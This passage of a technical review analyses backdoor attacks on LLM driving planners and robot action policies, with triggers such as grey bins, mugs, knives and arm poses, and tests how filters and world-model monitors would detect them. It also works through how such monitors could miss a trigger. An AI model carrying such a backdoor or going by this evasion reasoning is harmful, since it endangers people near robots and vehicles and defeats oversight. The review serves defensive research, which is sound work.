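| PaLM2 | Highway | 100% | 42.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% |
| PaLM2 | nuScenes | 36.0% | 2.0% | 74.0% → 70.0% |

In their abstract, Jiao and colleagues describe these success rates as "exceeding 65%" and reaching 90%. The results actually extend below and above that range, and both the lowest and highest figures are for PaLM2. On the highway task, its backdoor fired at every trigger but also at 42% of near misses. On nuScenes, it almost never misfired but missed nearly two-thirds of the triggers. Jiao and colleagues don't explain the difference. It looks as though the same method can produce a backdoor that fires too readily on one task and too rarely on another, in which case an attacker would have to test each combination of model and task.

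The test sets are small, as Jiao and colleagues acknowledge. The nuScenes figures come from 50 scenes, so PaLM2's 36% means 18 successes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 51%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the shortfall from 65%. GPT-3.5's 12% false alarm rate means six scenes out of 50, with an interval from about 5% to 24%, so the planner might misfire at as few as one near miss in twenty or as many as one in four.

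The triggered and near-miss tests also reuse streets from the harmless training data. The false alarm rate may therefore be lower than it would be on new streets, because the planner had already learned the right decisions for these ones. GPT-4 wrote the "correct" decisions for nuScenes, and they matched the majority choice of three people in nine of the ten scenes checked.

Jiao and colleagues point out that the backdoored planners still outperform the original models on clean inputs, as their imagined attacker promises. But on the highway, the scene-triggered backdoor lowered clean performance by 22 points for GPT-3.5 and almost 19 for PaLM2, whereas the trigger phrase never lowered it by more than 2.4. A careful buyer would be suspicious of a planner that picks the wrong lane in one case out of five when it only has to compare two numbers.

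### Defences while the agent runs

Jiao and colleagues tested ONION, the outlier-word filter that Qi, Chen and colleagues proposed in *ONION* (2020), against both the phrase and the scene. The filter relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. As *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) sets out, each word $i$ gets a suspicion score

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

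where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ is its perplexity without that word. The filter then deletes the words with the highest scores.

Deleting one word had no effect on the phrase attack. Deleting five reduced its success rate from 100% to 80%, and deleting ten reduced it to 24%. The ten deletions also lowered clean performance from 74% to 64%, and the planner took almost eight times as long. The filter barely reduced the scene attack's success rate, which was 78% without it and 76% after ten deletions.

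Like the colour words that ONION missed in poisoned prompts, an ordinary scene contains no outlier to remove. "A grey bin stands in the road ahead" reads about as naturally without "grey", so ONION gives the word a score close to zero. The trigger is in the sentence's meaning, but perplexity measures only how predictable the wording is. *RAP* (2021) had already reported that ONION failed to protect ordinary text classifiers against triggers that were whole natural sentences. In a car, a filter that did delete the bin from the description would also hide a real obstacle from the planner.

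The researchers tried to counter the poisoned notes by adding clean examples to the prompt. Two extra examples were enough to make PaLM2 mostly decide correctly, but the attack on GPT-3.5 still succeeded almost every time with ten. They also tested retraining as a defence, but only against the trigger phrase.

A second model that read the planner's reasoning might well detect the backdoor, but this simple check went untested. Before it accelerates at a grey bin, the backdoored planner writes that the scene satisfies a special rule about grey bins, and no such rule exists. An attacker could train the planner to leave this statement out, but the statement helps make the backdoor precise, and the attack succeeded in only 18% of cases when Jiao and colleagues used near misses without it. The check also requires the planner to write out its reasoning.

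### Why prompt-only poisoning did so badly

Jiao and colleagues also tested an older attack, *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), on their fine-tuned planners, and their results seem to contradict the earlier work. BadChain poisons only the worked examples in a prompt, adding a trigger phrase, an extra reasoning step and a wrong answer to some of them. In one version, the extra step multiplies the correct answer to a maths problem by 2.1. In the original tests, the attack's average success rate across six sets of reasoning questions ranged from 76.6% with Llama2 to 97.0% with GPT-4. On the fine-tuned driving planners it ranged from 5.6% to 48.4%, and on the household robot it was 20%.

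Later benchmarks have reproduced the original result. *ELBA-Bench* (2025) reports success rates of 79% for GPT-3.5 and 99% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one set of maths problems, and *BackdoorLLM* (2024) found rates only slightly below those originally published.

Some of the gap comes from how the two studies count successful attacks. Xiang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model reproduces the planted reasoning step, even if it doesn't reach the attacker's exact answer. They also report a stricter rate that requires the exact answer, which is closer to judging a planner by its final decision. The second column below averages that stricter rate over all their tasks and settings.

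| Model | BadChain on reasoning questions | Exact answer only | Highway planner | nuScenes planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.1% | 64% | 12.9% | 22.0% |
| PaLM2 | 87.1% | 56% | 5.6% | 10.0% |
| Llama2 | 76.6% | 38% | 48.4% | 26.0% |

The conflict mostly disappears for Llama2, but a large gap remains for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2. The choice of model can't explain that gap, because both studies include both models.

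Jiao and colleagues blame the complexity of embodied tasks together with the fine-tuning. Complexity is a weak explanation for the highway test, which is easier than most of the maths problems. Controlling a robot doesn't protect a model either, since Liu and colleagues' attacks on simulated robots had success rates above 80% with poisoned prompts and no fine-tuning.

The threat models also differ. BadChain's attacker can edit the prompt and the user's question but not the weights, while BALD's attacker controls the fine-tuning. This makes a direct comparison unfair and gives BALD a good reason to win it, but it does not explain why BadChain did so much worse than in its own earlier tests, where its attacker had the same limited access.

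That leaves the fine-tuning, which independent evidence suggests can weaken a model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) describes a 13-billion-parameter model that lost much of this ability when trained on a true-or-false task, partly because it began to give true-or-false answers to other questions. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) derived a similar loss mathematically for a simplified model. In their analysis, the loss is severe when training changes all the attention parameters, the weights that control how the model combines different parts of its input, and much smaller when it changes only one group of them. Neither work involves backdoors, but a model that no longer learns useful rules from its prompt should also be worse at learning harmful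 ones.

Fine-tuned planners still respond to their prompts. In BALD's knowledge attack, a phrase inside a retrieved example was enough to change the decision. The planner seems to react to a cue from its training but largely fail to infer a new rule from a few examples.

A poor set-up could also have lowered BadChain's success rate. Xiang and colleagues found that moving the trigger from the end of a maths question to the middle cut success on GPT-4 from 97% to 6%, and Jiao and colleagues give few details of how they adapted the attack to driving. Running BadChain on the same driving tasks with the original models would separate the effect of fine-tuning from other causes. Jiao and colleagues measured how well those models drive but report no BadChain results for them. Fine-tuning is in any case an unreliable defence against a poisoned prompt, because the LLaMA2 planner still chose the attacker's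 lane in almost half of the highway cases.

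## Physical objects as triggers in robots that act directly from camera images

The planners that Jiao and colleagues attacked receive the words "grey bin", which are always the same. A vision-language-action policy works from the camera image, so an attacker who wants to use an object as a trigger has to train the policy both to recognise the object and to misbehave when it appears.

### Why an object is harder to plant than a word

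A mug looks different depending on the angle and lighting, and the robot's own arm may hide it. Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Backdoor Attacks on MLLM Embodied Decision Making via Contrastive Trigger Learning*, treat this variation as the central problem for their attack, BEAT. When they only mixed poisoned examples into the training data, the agents often missed the object.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, compared an object with a word as a backdoor trigger. They planted a backdoor called BackdoorVLA in three policies, using a popcorn container, an extra word in the instruction, or both as the trigger. On average, the attack succeeded in 66.7% of runs with the word alone, 46.2% with the container alone, and 58.4% with both, so adding the container to the word made the attack less successful.

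The object also has to influence many steps in a row. An image classifier needs to make only one mistake, but a robot will carry a knife to a sofa only if it keeps choosing the movements the attacker wants. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) argues that this need for sustained control makes it harder to combine a reliable attack with few poisoned examples and good performance when the object is absent. An attacker who only wants the task to fail mostly avoids this problem, because one bad stretch of movement can ruin the task whatever the robot does next.

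### LIBERO and the kinds of triggered behaviour

Most of these experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. It has four suites of ten tasks, and each task comes with 50 demonstrations recorded by people steering the arm. In the Object suite, the arm puts groceries in a basket. In the Spatial suite, it has to find a bowl by its position. The Goal suite changes the task but keeps the same objects and layout. The Long suite, also called LIBERO-10, has tasks with several stages. An untampered OpenVLA completes 88.4% of Object tasks but only 53.7% of Long ones, according to *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

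Robots may be fairly easy to attack on the LIBERO benchmark. *Drop-Then-Recovery* reports that removing half the language-model blocks from a version of OpenVLA and then training it further raised its LIBERO score from 95.0% to 98.3%. The tasks apparently require little understanding of language, and a policy that barely relies on its instruction may be easier to divert from it.

*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, illustrates three attacks on the same Long task, in which the arm should put a tin of soup and some tomato sauce in a basket. Under BadVLA, the arm moves away from the groceries. Under GoBA, it picks up a box labelled as toxic instead. Under DropVLA, it reaches for the right object, but the gripper opens and interrupts the task. In BEAT, a separate attack with a longer hostile plan, a household agent abandons its chore and carries out a series of actions for the attacker.

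Shortly before these attacks, *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor* used objects as triggers for backdoors in agents that follow written directions through unfamiliar surroundings.

### Task failure

*BadVLA*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, describes an attack that makes the robot fail but does not control how it fails. The attacker controls the training, which has two stages. The policy's vision component turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, which the rest of the policy uses to choose an action. In the first stage, the attacker trains the vision component to keep the usual representations for ordinary images but produce very different ones when the trigger is present. This reduced the similarity between the representations of an image with and without the trigger from 0.98 to 0.21, on a scale where 1 means the two lists point in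 the same direction.

In the second stage, the attacker freezes the vision component and trains the rest of the policy on clean data, so this stage contains no bad demonstrations for an auditor to find. The rest of the policy learns the tasks well, but its training never includes anything like the representations that the vision component produces when the trigger is in view. When it receives one, its actions are incoherent. The arm tends to start normally and then drift until it misses its grasp.

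The researchers tested variants of OpenVLA on LIBERO with three triggers. The average attack success rates were 98.3% for a block, 97.8% for a red mug and 96.1% for a red stick. The mug and stick represent physical objects, but the block is a patch of pixels drawn on the image. Without a trigger, the backdoored policies completed 93% to 100% of tasks in each suite, about as many as untampered policies. With a trigger, they completed no tasks in ten of the twelve combinations of trigger and suite, and 5% in the other two.

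These figures don't show that the block is the best trigger. No run succeeded with the block in view, and its score is below 100% only because BadVLA's formula penalises lost clean performance. The success rates are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests about 60 runs per suite. If so, one or two extra failures in clean runs would explain most of the shortfall.

*BadVLA* also reports that simple data poisoning failed completely. Pairing the trigger with random actions produced a policy that could not do any task, with or without the trigger. Data poisoning can still work in other settings, however, so an attacker does not have to control the training. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared random wrong movements with consistent ones on a small policy called SmolVLA. Random movements gave attack success rates of 68% to 76% and damaged clean performance, while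 consistent ones brought both attack success and clean performance to around 90%. The next two attacks use poisoned demonstrations that give the policy a pattern to learn, which random actions do not.

*FlipVLA* (2026) describes an attack that needs no poisoned data. The attacker flips selected bits in the stored weights of a trained policy so that it fails when a chosen object is in view. This requires detailed knowledge of the model and a way to alter its stored weights, but inspecting the training data would not reveal the attack.

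### A redirected goal

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes GoBA, an attack in which the attacker only adds demonstrations to a training set and needs no access to the model. The attack made a simulated arm pick up a box with a toxic-material label and put it on the right side of the table, although the instruction asked for something else. The added demonstrations made up 10% of the training data.

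The researchers then sorted triggered runs by whether the arm touched nothing, touched the box without finishing, or put the box where the attacker wanted it. π0 finished the attacker's task in 97.0% of runs on average, and OpenVLA in 58.4%. But OpenVLA at least touched the box in 93% to 98% of runs, depending on the suite, so most of the gap comes from poorer manipulation rather than a weaker backdoor. Clean performance fell by at most 0.3 percentage points in any suite for either policy.

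Objects that are hard to grasp produced the same pattern. When the trigger was a knife, OpenVLA finished the attacker's task in 25.6% of runs and touched the knife without finishing in another 59.0%. A dropped knife is still dangerous near a person, so a score that counts only finished tasks can understate the harm.

Zhou and colleagues tested how specific a trigger was by varying the size and packaging of a packet of cookies. Even a packet with a thousandth of the original volume worked if the training demonstrations had used that size. But a policy trained with one size usually did not respond to another, and one trained with a plain black or white packet did not respond to other packaging. The kites in Liu and colleagues' photograph task were interchangeable because the software detected kites as a category. The cookie trigger was closer to one particular appearance, which should reduce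 accidental activations but makes the attack more dependent on the conditions in which the object appears.

With extra packets on the table, three in all, the share of runs in which the robot finished the attacker's task fell from 62.3% to 27.2%. In some runs, the arm picked up the right packet and then stopped moving. Zhou and colleagues suspect that another packet near the starting spot made it look as though the arm had not yet picked anything up. If so, the scene that correctly triggered the hostile behaviour gave the wrong cue a few seconds later, which illustrates why sustained control is difficult.

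The attack also weakened with fewer malicious demonstrations. When 10% of demonstrations were malicious, 84.9% of triggered runs reached the attacker's goal. This fell to 66.5% at 2%, or one malicious demonstration per task, and to 22.9% at 1%, where the attack worked only on tasks that had a malicious demonstration. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* aims to make 1% sufficient by tailoring the trigger's surface, size and position to the policy. This tailoring may be a drawback for an attacker who wants the trigger to pass as an ordinary object.

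Filtering the training data can stop some of these attacks with little effort. Zhou and colleagues grouped demonstrations by the arm's final position, which identified every malicious demonstration when the attacker's destination was unusual. The method failed when the arm put the attacker's object in the same basket as the groceries.

BackdoorVLA redirects the robot to a different LIBERO task, and the attack counts as successful only if the robot carries out the attacker's chosen sequence of actions. Li and colleagues poisoned 4% of the demonstrations. When the popcorn container and the extra word appeared together, the attack succeeded in 75.4% of runs on OpenVLA, 51.6% on SpatialVLA and 48.2% on π0-fast, a version of π0 that predicts actions as tokens. Clean performance was 87.6%, 61.0% and 75.5% respectively.

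An attacker can't make a robot perform much better than it normally does. SpatialVLA completed 19% of ordinary Long tasks and 21% of the attacker's. The container was a weak trigger in the Goal suite, where it triggered OpenVLA in 5.3% of runs by itself, compared with 100% for the word. A plausible reason is that the scenes in this suite look alike, so the policy has to rely on the instruction to identify the task.

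### One wrong action

A robot holding something fragile can do damage with a single command. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA on the Spatial suite to open the gripper when a trigger appeared. In simulation, the trigger was a red dot in the top-left corner of the camera image. They switched the dot on once the arm had lifted an object above a set height, and counted an attack as successful only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds.

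The attack succeeded in 98.7% to 99.8% of runs, depending on the amount of poison. The smallest amount was 0.31% of 432 demonstrations, or about one. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy kept at least 98.5% of the untampered policy's success rate. Implanting a single action evidently takes far less poison than implanting a whole task, since no further steps have to succeed after the gripper opens.

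The word "carefully" was a less reliable trigger. It worked every time when 5% of the demonstrations contained it, but at the lowest percentage its success rate averaged 31% and varied widely between training runs. When Xu and colleagues moved the policy to the Goal suite without retraining, the dot still worked in 96.3% of runs, but the word worked in only 0.7%. An and colleagues also observe that these policies tend to respond more to images than to small changes in wording.

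This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found a word more effective than an object. The results differ partly because Li and colleagues poisoned 4% of the data, close to the level at which Xu and colleagues' word also worked. The other reason is probably that a dot in a fixed place is a much easier visual cue than a container on a table. When Xu and colleagues moved the dot to the centre of the image, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. Position made little difference in *BadVLA*, perhaps because its attacker changes the vision component directly, but an attacker who can only poison data may have to show the trigger in many positions.

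### A hostile plan of many steps

*BEAT*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, attacks agents that choose actions, such as picking up an object, from camera images, while the simulator carries out the detailed movements. In one household simulator, VAB-OmniGibson, the sight of a knife makes the agent abandon its chore and put the knife on a sofa. In another, EB-ALFRED, the agent picks up a vase and drops it on the floor. Successful attacks took nine steps on average. Zhan and colleagues judged success by the final state of the room, so any sequence of actions that achieved the attacker's goal counted.

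The researchers trained the agents on images showing the trigger in many places and from many angles, then on pairs of images with and without the object so that the agents would distinguish the two more sharply. In OmniGibson, the attack succeeded in 77.9% of runs with the open model Qwen2-VL and 74.1% with InternVL3. In EB-ALFRED, it succeeded in 59.2% of runs with Qwen2-VL and 80.8% with InternVL3. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not allow the paired training for GPT-4o, and the attack on that model succeeded in 32.4% of OmniGibson runs and 55.8% of EB-ALFRED runs.

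Without the trigger, the two open models with the full attack completed only 18% to 34% of their chores. This was slightly better than the same models trained on harmless data alone, so the backdoor did not cause the weakness. The agents were far better at the attacker's task than at their users' tasks. The attacker's task was always the same and the training data demonstrated it repeatedly, while the chores varied. Few people would install a household agent that fails this often, and it is not yet known how well the attack would work on a competent one.

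In EB-ALFRED, the attack failed mostly because the agent did not react to a vase that was small or partly hidden. In OmniGibson, the agent often reacted to the knife but then failed to navigate or grasp properly. The agent's written reasoning could mention the knife and an invented "KNIFE law". A second model might catch this, as with the invented rule about grey bins.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

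The table gives the results in simulation. Clean performance is the share of ordinary tasks completed, unless stated otherwise. The BEAT results are for the full attack on the two open models.

| Attack | Model and benchmark | Trigger | What counts as success | Attack success | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | OpenVLA variants, LIBERO | Drawn block, mug or stick | Any task failure, adjusted for clean performance | 98.3%, 97.8%, 96.1% | 93–100% |
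| GoBA | OpenVLA, LIBERO | Box with a toxic label | Box reaches the attacker's chosen place | 58.4% | 59–93% |
| GoBA | π0, LIBERO | Box with a toxic label | Box reaches the attacker's chosen place | 97.0% | 87–99% |
| BackdoorVLA | OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, LIBERO | Popcorn container and a word | Robot carries out the attacker's chosen sequence | 58.4% | 61–88% |
| DropVLA | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | Drawn red dot | Gripper opens within 0.05 seconds | 98.7–99.8% | 98.5–99.2% of the untampered policy's |
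| BEAT | Qwen2-VL and InternVL3, two household simulators | Knife or vase | Room ends in the state the attacker wanted | 59–81% | 18–34% |

A higher percentage in this table doesn't mean a stronger attack, because the papers measure success differently. GoBA reports several scores for the same OpenVLA attack. The robot failed at the user's task in 98.9% of triggered runs, which gives an attack success rate of 99.6% under BadVLA's formula. It finished the attacker's task in 58.4%. BackdoorVLA's average is also 58.4%, but this is a coincidence, since that figure covers three policies and counts a different result as success.

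Counting every task failure as a successful attack overstates a backdoor's effect when the robot is already unreliable. An untampered OpenVLA fails at about 46% of Long tasks, so a trigger with no effect would have an attack success rate of about 46%. Li and colleagues point out this problem in their own tests of BadVLA, where they counted all failures. BadVLA's original formula avoids it by comparing the attacked policy with a clean one.

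Results for the same model also vary between papers. The untampered OpenVLA in the BadVLA experiments completed 96.7% of Long tasks, while GoBA's completed 53.7%, probably because the teams fine-tuned the model differently. Papers can also define success differently for the same attack. Li and colleagues tested DropVLA under its earlier name, TabVLA, and counted runs in which the arm stayed still throughout. They got 97.0% on OpenVLA with the red dot, close to Xu and colleagues' figure, but Xu and colleagues counted runs in which the gripper opened within a twentieth of a second.

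### A trigger in the robot's own pose

Many policies take in more than an image $I_t$ and an instruction $T$. They also receive the robot's state $s_t$, such as the angles of its joints, and use all three to choose an action:

$$a_t = \pi(I_t, T, s_t)$$

State Backdoor, which Guo and colleagues published in January 2026, uses the robot's state as the trigger, activating when the arm starts a task in a particular pose. The researchers chose a pose close to the normal starting one so that people would not notice. In their scenario, an attacker who wants only to make the task fail poisons the training data and later sets the pose while working as a maintenance technician.

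This leaves image-based defences without an object to look for. When Guo and colleagues compressed the camera images to half their original quality, the attack still succeeded in 86% of runs, and performance without the trigger dropped considerably. They also tried Semantic Shield, which directs a model's visual attention to meaningful parts of the image, but it reduced attack success only from 90.0% to 89.7% on average.

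Cleaning up images did little against visible triggers either. Compressing the images to 20% quality left BadVLA with an average attack success rate of 97.7%, and adding random noise did not weaken BackdoorVLA. A person or an object detector can at least look for a trigger such as a mug, but an arm at a slightly unusual angle doesn't stand out, because arms are often at unusual angles. Foot pressure, the trigger in Zhang and colleagues' walking robot, poses the same difficulty. A defence against either of these triggers has to examine the state readings, the policy's internal signals or the robot's behaviour.

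The obvious countermeasure is to have conventional software move the arm to a trusted starting pose before each task. Guo and colleagues did not report testing this. It should defeat an attacker who can only leave the arm in the wrong position, but a technician who can miscalibrate the joint sensors might make the trusted pose register as the trigger. The arm also leaves its starting pose as soon as it moves, so the trigger would probably be more useful for making a task go wrong at the start than for carrying out a long hostile plan.

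The simulated results for State Backdoor should be treated with some caution. Guo and colleagues define attack success as task failure, and they report 45.7% attack success on the Long suite against a policy called ACT. Without the trigger, ACT completed 48.3% of tasks and so failed 51.7%, which means that by this definition it failed less often with the trigger than without it. Either the definition was different in simulation or some of the figures are wrong.

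### Results on physical robots

The original BadVLA, GoBA and BEAT experiments used only simulation. The other three papers tested their attacks on real robot arms, and Guo and colleagues also tested BadVLA on theirs.

| Attack | Robot and model | Trigger | Physical runs | Attack success | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DropVLA | Franka arm, π0-fast | Blue cube | 200 | 20% | Not reported |
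| BackdoorVLA | Franka arm, π0-fast | Blue cube and a word | 200 | 50% | 60% |
| BadVLA, run by Guo and colleagues | SO-101 arm, five models | Visible object | 100 per task, five tasks | 54–76% | 75–95% |
| State Backdoor | SO-101 arm, five models | Starting pose | 100 per task, five tasks | 90–98% | 79–97% |

DropVLA's success rate fell the most, from nearly 100% in simulation to 20%. The cube stayed where it had been during training, but its position in the camera image changed as the arm moved, and the attack had already been sensitive to position in simulation. Given the number of runs, the true rate is probably between 15% and 26%, and some of the drops may have been accidents that the attack didn't cause. Li and colleagues also report 20% for the same attack, over 200 trials. Several people worked on both papers and the tasks match, so this looks like one experiment reported twice and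 shouldn't count as a replication.

The robot backdoored in BackdoorVLA completed the attacker's task 50% of the time and ordinary tasks only 60% of the time, so the attack was more effective than it appears beside the simulated results. In one version, the robot put fried chicken on a plate when the trigger was present, and in the other it put the chicken in a rubbish bin. But the trigger combined the cube with a word, which was the stronger trigger in simulation, so the result doesn't show that the cube alone could have redirected the robot.

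State Backdoor did best on a real arm, which Guo and colleagues convincingly attribute to joint angles not changing with lighting or camera position. Their comparison with BadVLA is less certain because they had an interest in beating it and had to adapt the attack, which its inventors had tested only in simulation. They also report rates to a tenth of a percentage point, which 100 trials cannot produce, so the number of runs behind each figure is unclear.

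The physical results for objects are therefore weak, but this may be due more to how the researchers planted the triggers than to limits on what a policy can learn to recognise. Xu and colleagues trained with the cube in one place, whereas Zhan and colleagues varied the position and viewpoint, and their simulated agents reacted to a knife in 92.3% of tests in unfamiliar settings such as bathrooms and gardens. Training a real arm with the object in many positions would be slow, since someone has to record each demonstration, but it requires no new technique.

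## Comparing what a robot sees with what a world model predicted

No defender could list every object or pose that an attacker might choose as a trigger. A monitor can look for the effects of a backdoor without such a list by comparing what the robot sees with what a world model predicted.

Three checks use a world model's predictions. A prediction-error check compares what the robot observes with what the world model predicted. An action-agreement check gives the policy both the real image and the predicted one, and compares the actions it chooses. An imagined-outcome check predicts the result of a proposed action and blocks the action if the result looks unsafe. These checks were designed to catch faulty joints, doctored images and dangerous movements, so how they would perform against a backdoor has to be inferred.

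One invented example illustrates all three checks. A user asks a robot arm to put a plate in a rack. An attacker has trained the arm's policy to pick up a knife whenever a mug is on the table. The example assumes that nobody has tampered with the world model, since that could defeat any of these checks.

### Prediction error

Developers often discard a world model once they have trained the policy. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept the world model running beside the finished policy. At every step it predicts the next $n = 16$ observations. Once the robot has made the real observations, the system averages the differences:

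$$e_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\hat{o}_{t+i} - o_{t+i}\right|$$

A monitor can stop the robot when $e_t$ passes a threshold. The policy and the world model were trained on the same experience, so Domberg and Schildbach assume that when the world model predicts badly, the situation is unfamiliar to the policy too.

They tested this on several simulated robots. When they raised gravity by 50%, a walking figure dropped to its knees, and the error rose each time it fell. In another test, an arm picked up a ball and held it at a target. After 480 steps, they tripled the elbow's gear ratio, so the same command turned the joint further. The average error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. The largest discrepancy was in the elbow's speed of rotation, which would help an engineer find the fault.

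In the arm test, the error had already peaked at about 1.5 while the healthy arm was finding and lifting the ball, so a fixed threshold low enough to catch the faulty elbow would have stopped the arm when nothing was wrong. Some other changes raised the average error no more than ordinary noise did, and Domberg and Schildbach suggest watching individual measurements instead.

The check also worked on a real 600-gram quadcopter flying around a one-metre square. When someone hit the quadcopter with a broomstick, the error jumped and then returned to its earlier level. These examples all come from individual runs, without detection or false alarm rates, so they show that the signal exists but not how reliable an alarm based on it would be.

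Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, had been working on a related method since 2023. It looks for novelties, meaning lasting changes in how the world looks or behaves, and doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold. Their world model compresses the current situation into a state $z_t$, using a memory $h_t$ of what has happened and the new image $o_t$. Let $p_t$ be its belief about the state given both, and let $h_0$ be an empty memory. The situation counts as normal if

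$$D\big(p_t \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big) \;\le\; D\big(p_t \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0)\big) - D\big(p_t \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0, o_t)\big)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The left side measures surprise, or how far the new image moves the model's belief from the one based on memory alone. The right side measures how much closer the image, without any memory, brings the model to its full belief. With invented numbers, a surprise of 0.5 against a right side of 3 − 1 = 2 is normal. If the world changes, the surprise might rise to 4 while the right side falls to 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the system raises an alarm.

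This rule had a false alarm rate of 1% or less in unchanged video games and simulated control tasks. An older detector had rates of 17% to 43% on the games. The rule caught some changes almost immediately, such as cars turning invisible in a road-crossing game. It performed close to chance when the researchers altered the damping on a simulated four-legged robot, so it can miss subtle physical changes.

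Nobody planted a backdoor in these experiments, so the mug example here is reasoning rather than an experimental result. Suppose the mug has been on the table from the start. The policy commands the arm to move towards the knife. The world model takes that command and predicts that the arm will move towards the knife, which it does. The joints are sound and gravity is normal, so the prediction error stays small. The check measures whether a movement had its expected effect, and it doesn't take the user's request into account.

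Predicting 16 steps ahead doesn't necessarily help detect the backdoor. To predict past the first step, Domberg and Schildbach's system needs the robot's later actions, which it gets by running the same policy on the predicted states. If those states include the mug, the backdoored policy will pick up the knife in the prediction, just as the real robot does. If the system made its predictions with a clean policy instead, the predicted arm would pick up the plate, and the error would be large. But a developer who had a clean policy for the same job would have little reason to run the suspect one.

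The check is more likely to detect the attack if somebody puts the mug down mid-run. Predictions made just before then include neither the mug nor the reach for the knife, so the error would rise for up to 16 steps. However, it would also rise if somebody put down a harmless object, such as a spoon. A BadVLA-style attack might be easier to notice, because the arm moves incoherently once triggered and could end up in positions that the world model has never learned to predict.

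The detector's accuracy also depends on the training data. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent that always crossed a room from left to right, and their detector flagged the back of an ordinary door, which the agent had hardly seen. Accuracy in this test rose from 49% to 91% when they trained the agent from both sides. An attacker could also benefit if the world model learned from the same poisoned demonstrations as the policy, because an arm picking up a knife beside a mug would then be familiar to the model and might not be flagged.

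### Counting false alarms by run

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but it means very different things depending on whether it counts steps or whole runs. If each step of a harmless run has a chance $\alpha$ of raising an alarm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $T$ steps is

$$P(\text{false alarm in a run}) = 1 - (1 - \alpha)^T$$

For a run of 300 steps with $\alpha = 0.01$, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, so about 95% of harmless runs would set off the alarm. To keep that to 5%, the monitor could raise a false alarm at no more than about one step in 5,850.

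Real steps aren't independent, because prediction errors tend to cluster when the arm grasps something or the light changes. If the errors rose and fell together in blocks of ten steps, a run would have 30 chances to raise a false alarm instead of 300, and about 26% of harmless runs would raise one, rather than 95%. A developer can't know the size of the blocks in advance.

Setting the threshold from whole runs is safer. A developer could run the robot 200 times under trusted conditions, note the highest error in each run, and choose a threshold that only ten runs exceed. About 5% of new harmless runs should then raise an alarm, as long as conditions stay the same.

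This reduces sensitivity. If other runs of Domberg and Schildbach's arm resembled the one they describe, the peak during lifting would push the threshold to about 1.5 or higher, and the faulty elbow would go unnoticed. A separate threshold for each phase of the task would help, but the developer would have to calibrate the thresholds jointly because each one adds a chance of a false alarm.

### Action agreement

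The action-agreement check is older than the current generation of robot policies. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, developed it to protect game-playing programs from adversarial examples. Their world model predicts the current image from earlier images and actions. The policy $\pi$ then processes the real image $o_t$ and the predicted image $\hat{o}_t$ separately, and each time assigns a probability to every possible action $a$. The check adds up the differences:

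$$d_t = \sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid o_t) - \pi(a \mid \hat{o}_t)\right|$$

It raises an alarm if $d_t$ exceeds a threshold. For example, suppose the policy assigns 90% to "up" and 10% to "down" on the real image, but 20% to "up" and 80% to "down" on the predicted one. The distance is then 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2.

Lin and colleagues tested the check on five Atari games, with a world model trained on a million frames from each. They attacked half of the time steps with faint changes to the image, and counted only the attacks that changed the program's action. Their check generally did better than three detectors that examine a single image. After an alarm, the program could act on the predicted image instead, and it kept much of its score this way even when a large share of the images had been altered. In Pong, the only game where the researchers measured this, detection improved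 with the quality of the world model.

The check continued to detect attacks that lasted 200 frames in a row. The attacker in these tests knew the policy's weights but not that the check existed. More important for backdoors, the method relies on the world model not reproducing the faint adversarial pattern that misleads the policy, so that the predicted image comes out clean.

A mug is a different kind of trigger because a good world model should reproduce it. If the mug was visible in the earlier images, it will also be in the predicted one. The policy will then choose to reach for the knife whether it is given the real image or the predicted one, so $d_t$ will be close to zero. This is also an inference, but it follows fairly directly from how the check works. A poor world model that left out small objects might expose the mug by accident, but it would also cause disagreements whenever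 the robot had to handle something small.

This check works best when the trigger first appears. The real image then contains the mug but the predicted image doesn't, so the two actions should differ. A frame or so later, the mug is part of the history the world model uses to make its predictions, and the actions may no longer differ.

Checking a single moment might be enough to catch DropVLA in simulation, where the red dot appeared suddenly and the gripper opened almost at once, but the robot would have to wait for the check's result before each action. In the physical version of that attack, the trigger was a blue cube, which would probably pass the check if it had been on the table since the start. A starting pose used as a trigger would probably pass too, because there are no earlier observations from which to predict it.

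Acting on the predicted image would help little here, because it would delay the robot's response to the mug by only one frame. After that, the prediction would contain the mug too.

### Imagined outcomes

A monitor that checks what an action will lead to can work without a mismatch between prediction and reality. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) presents such a monitor, built around a world-action model, which is a robot policy that predicts video and generates commands in the same system.

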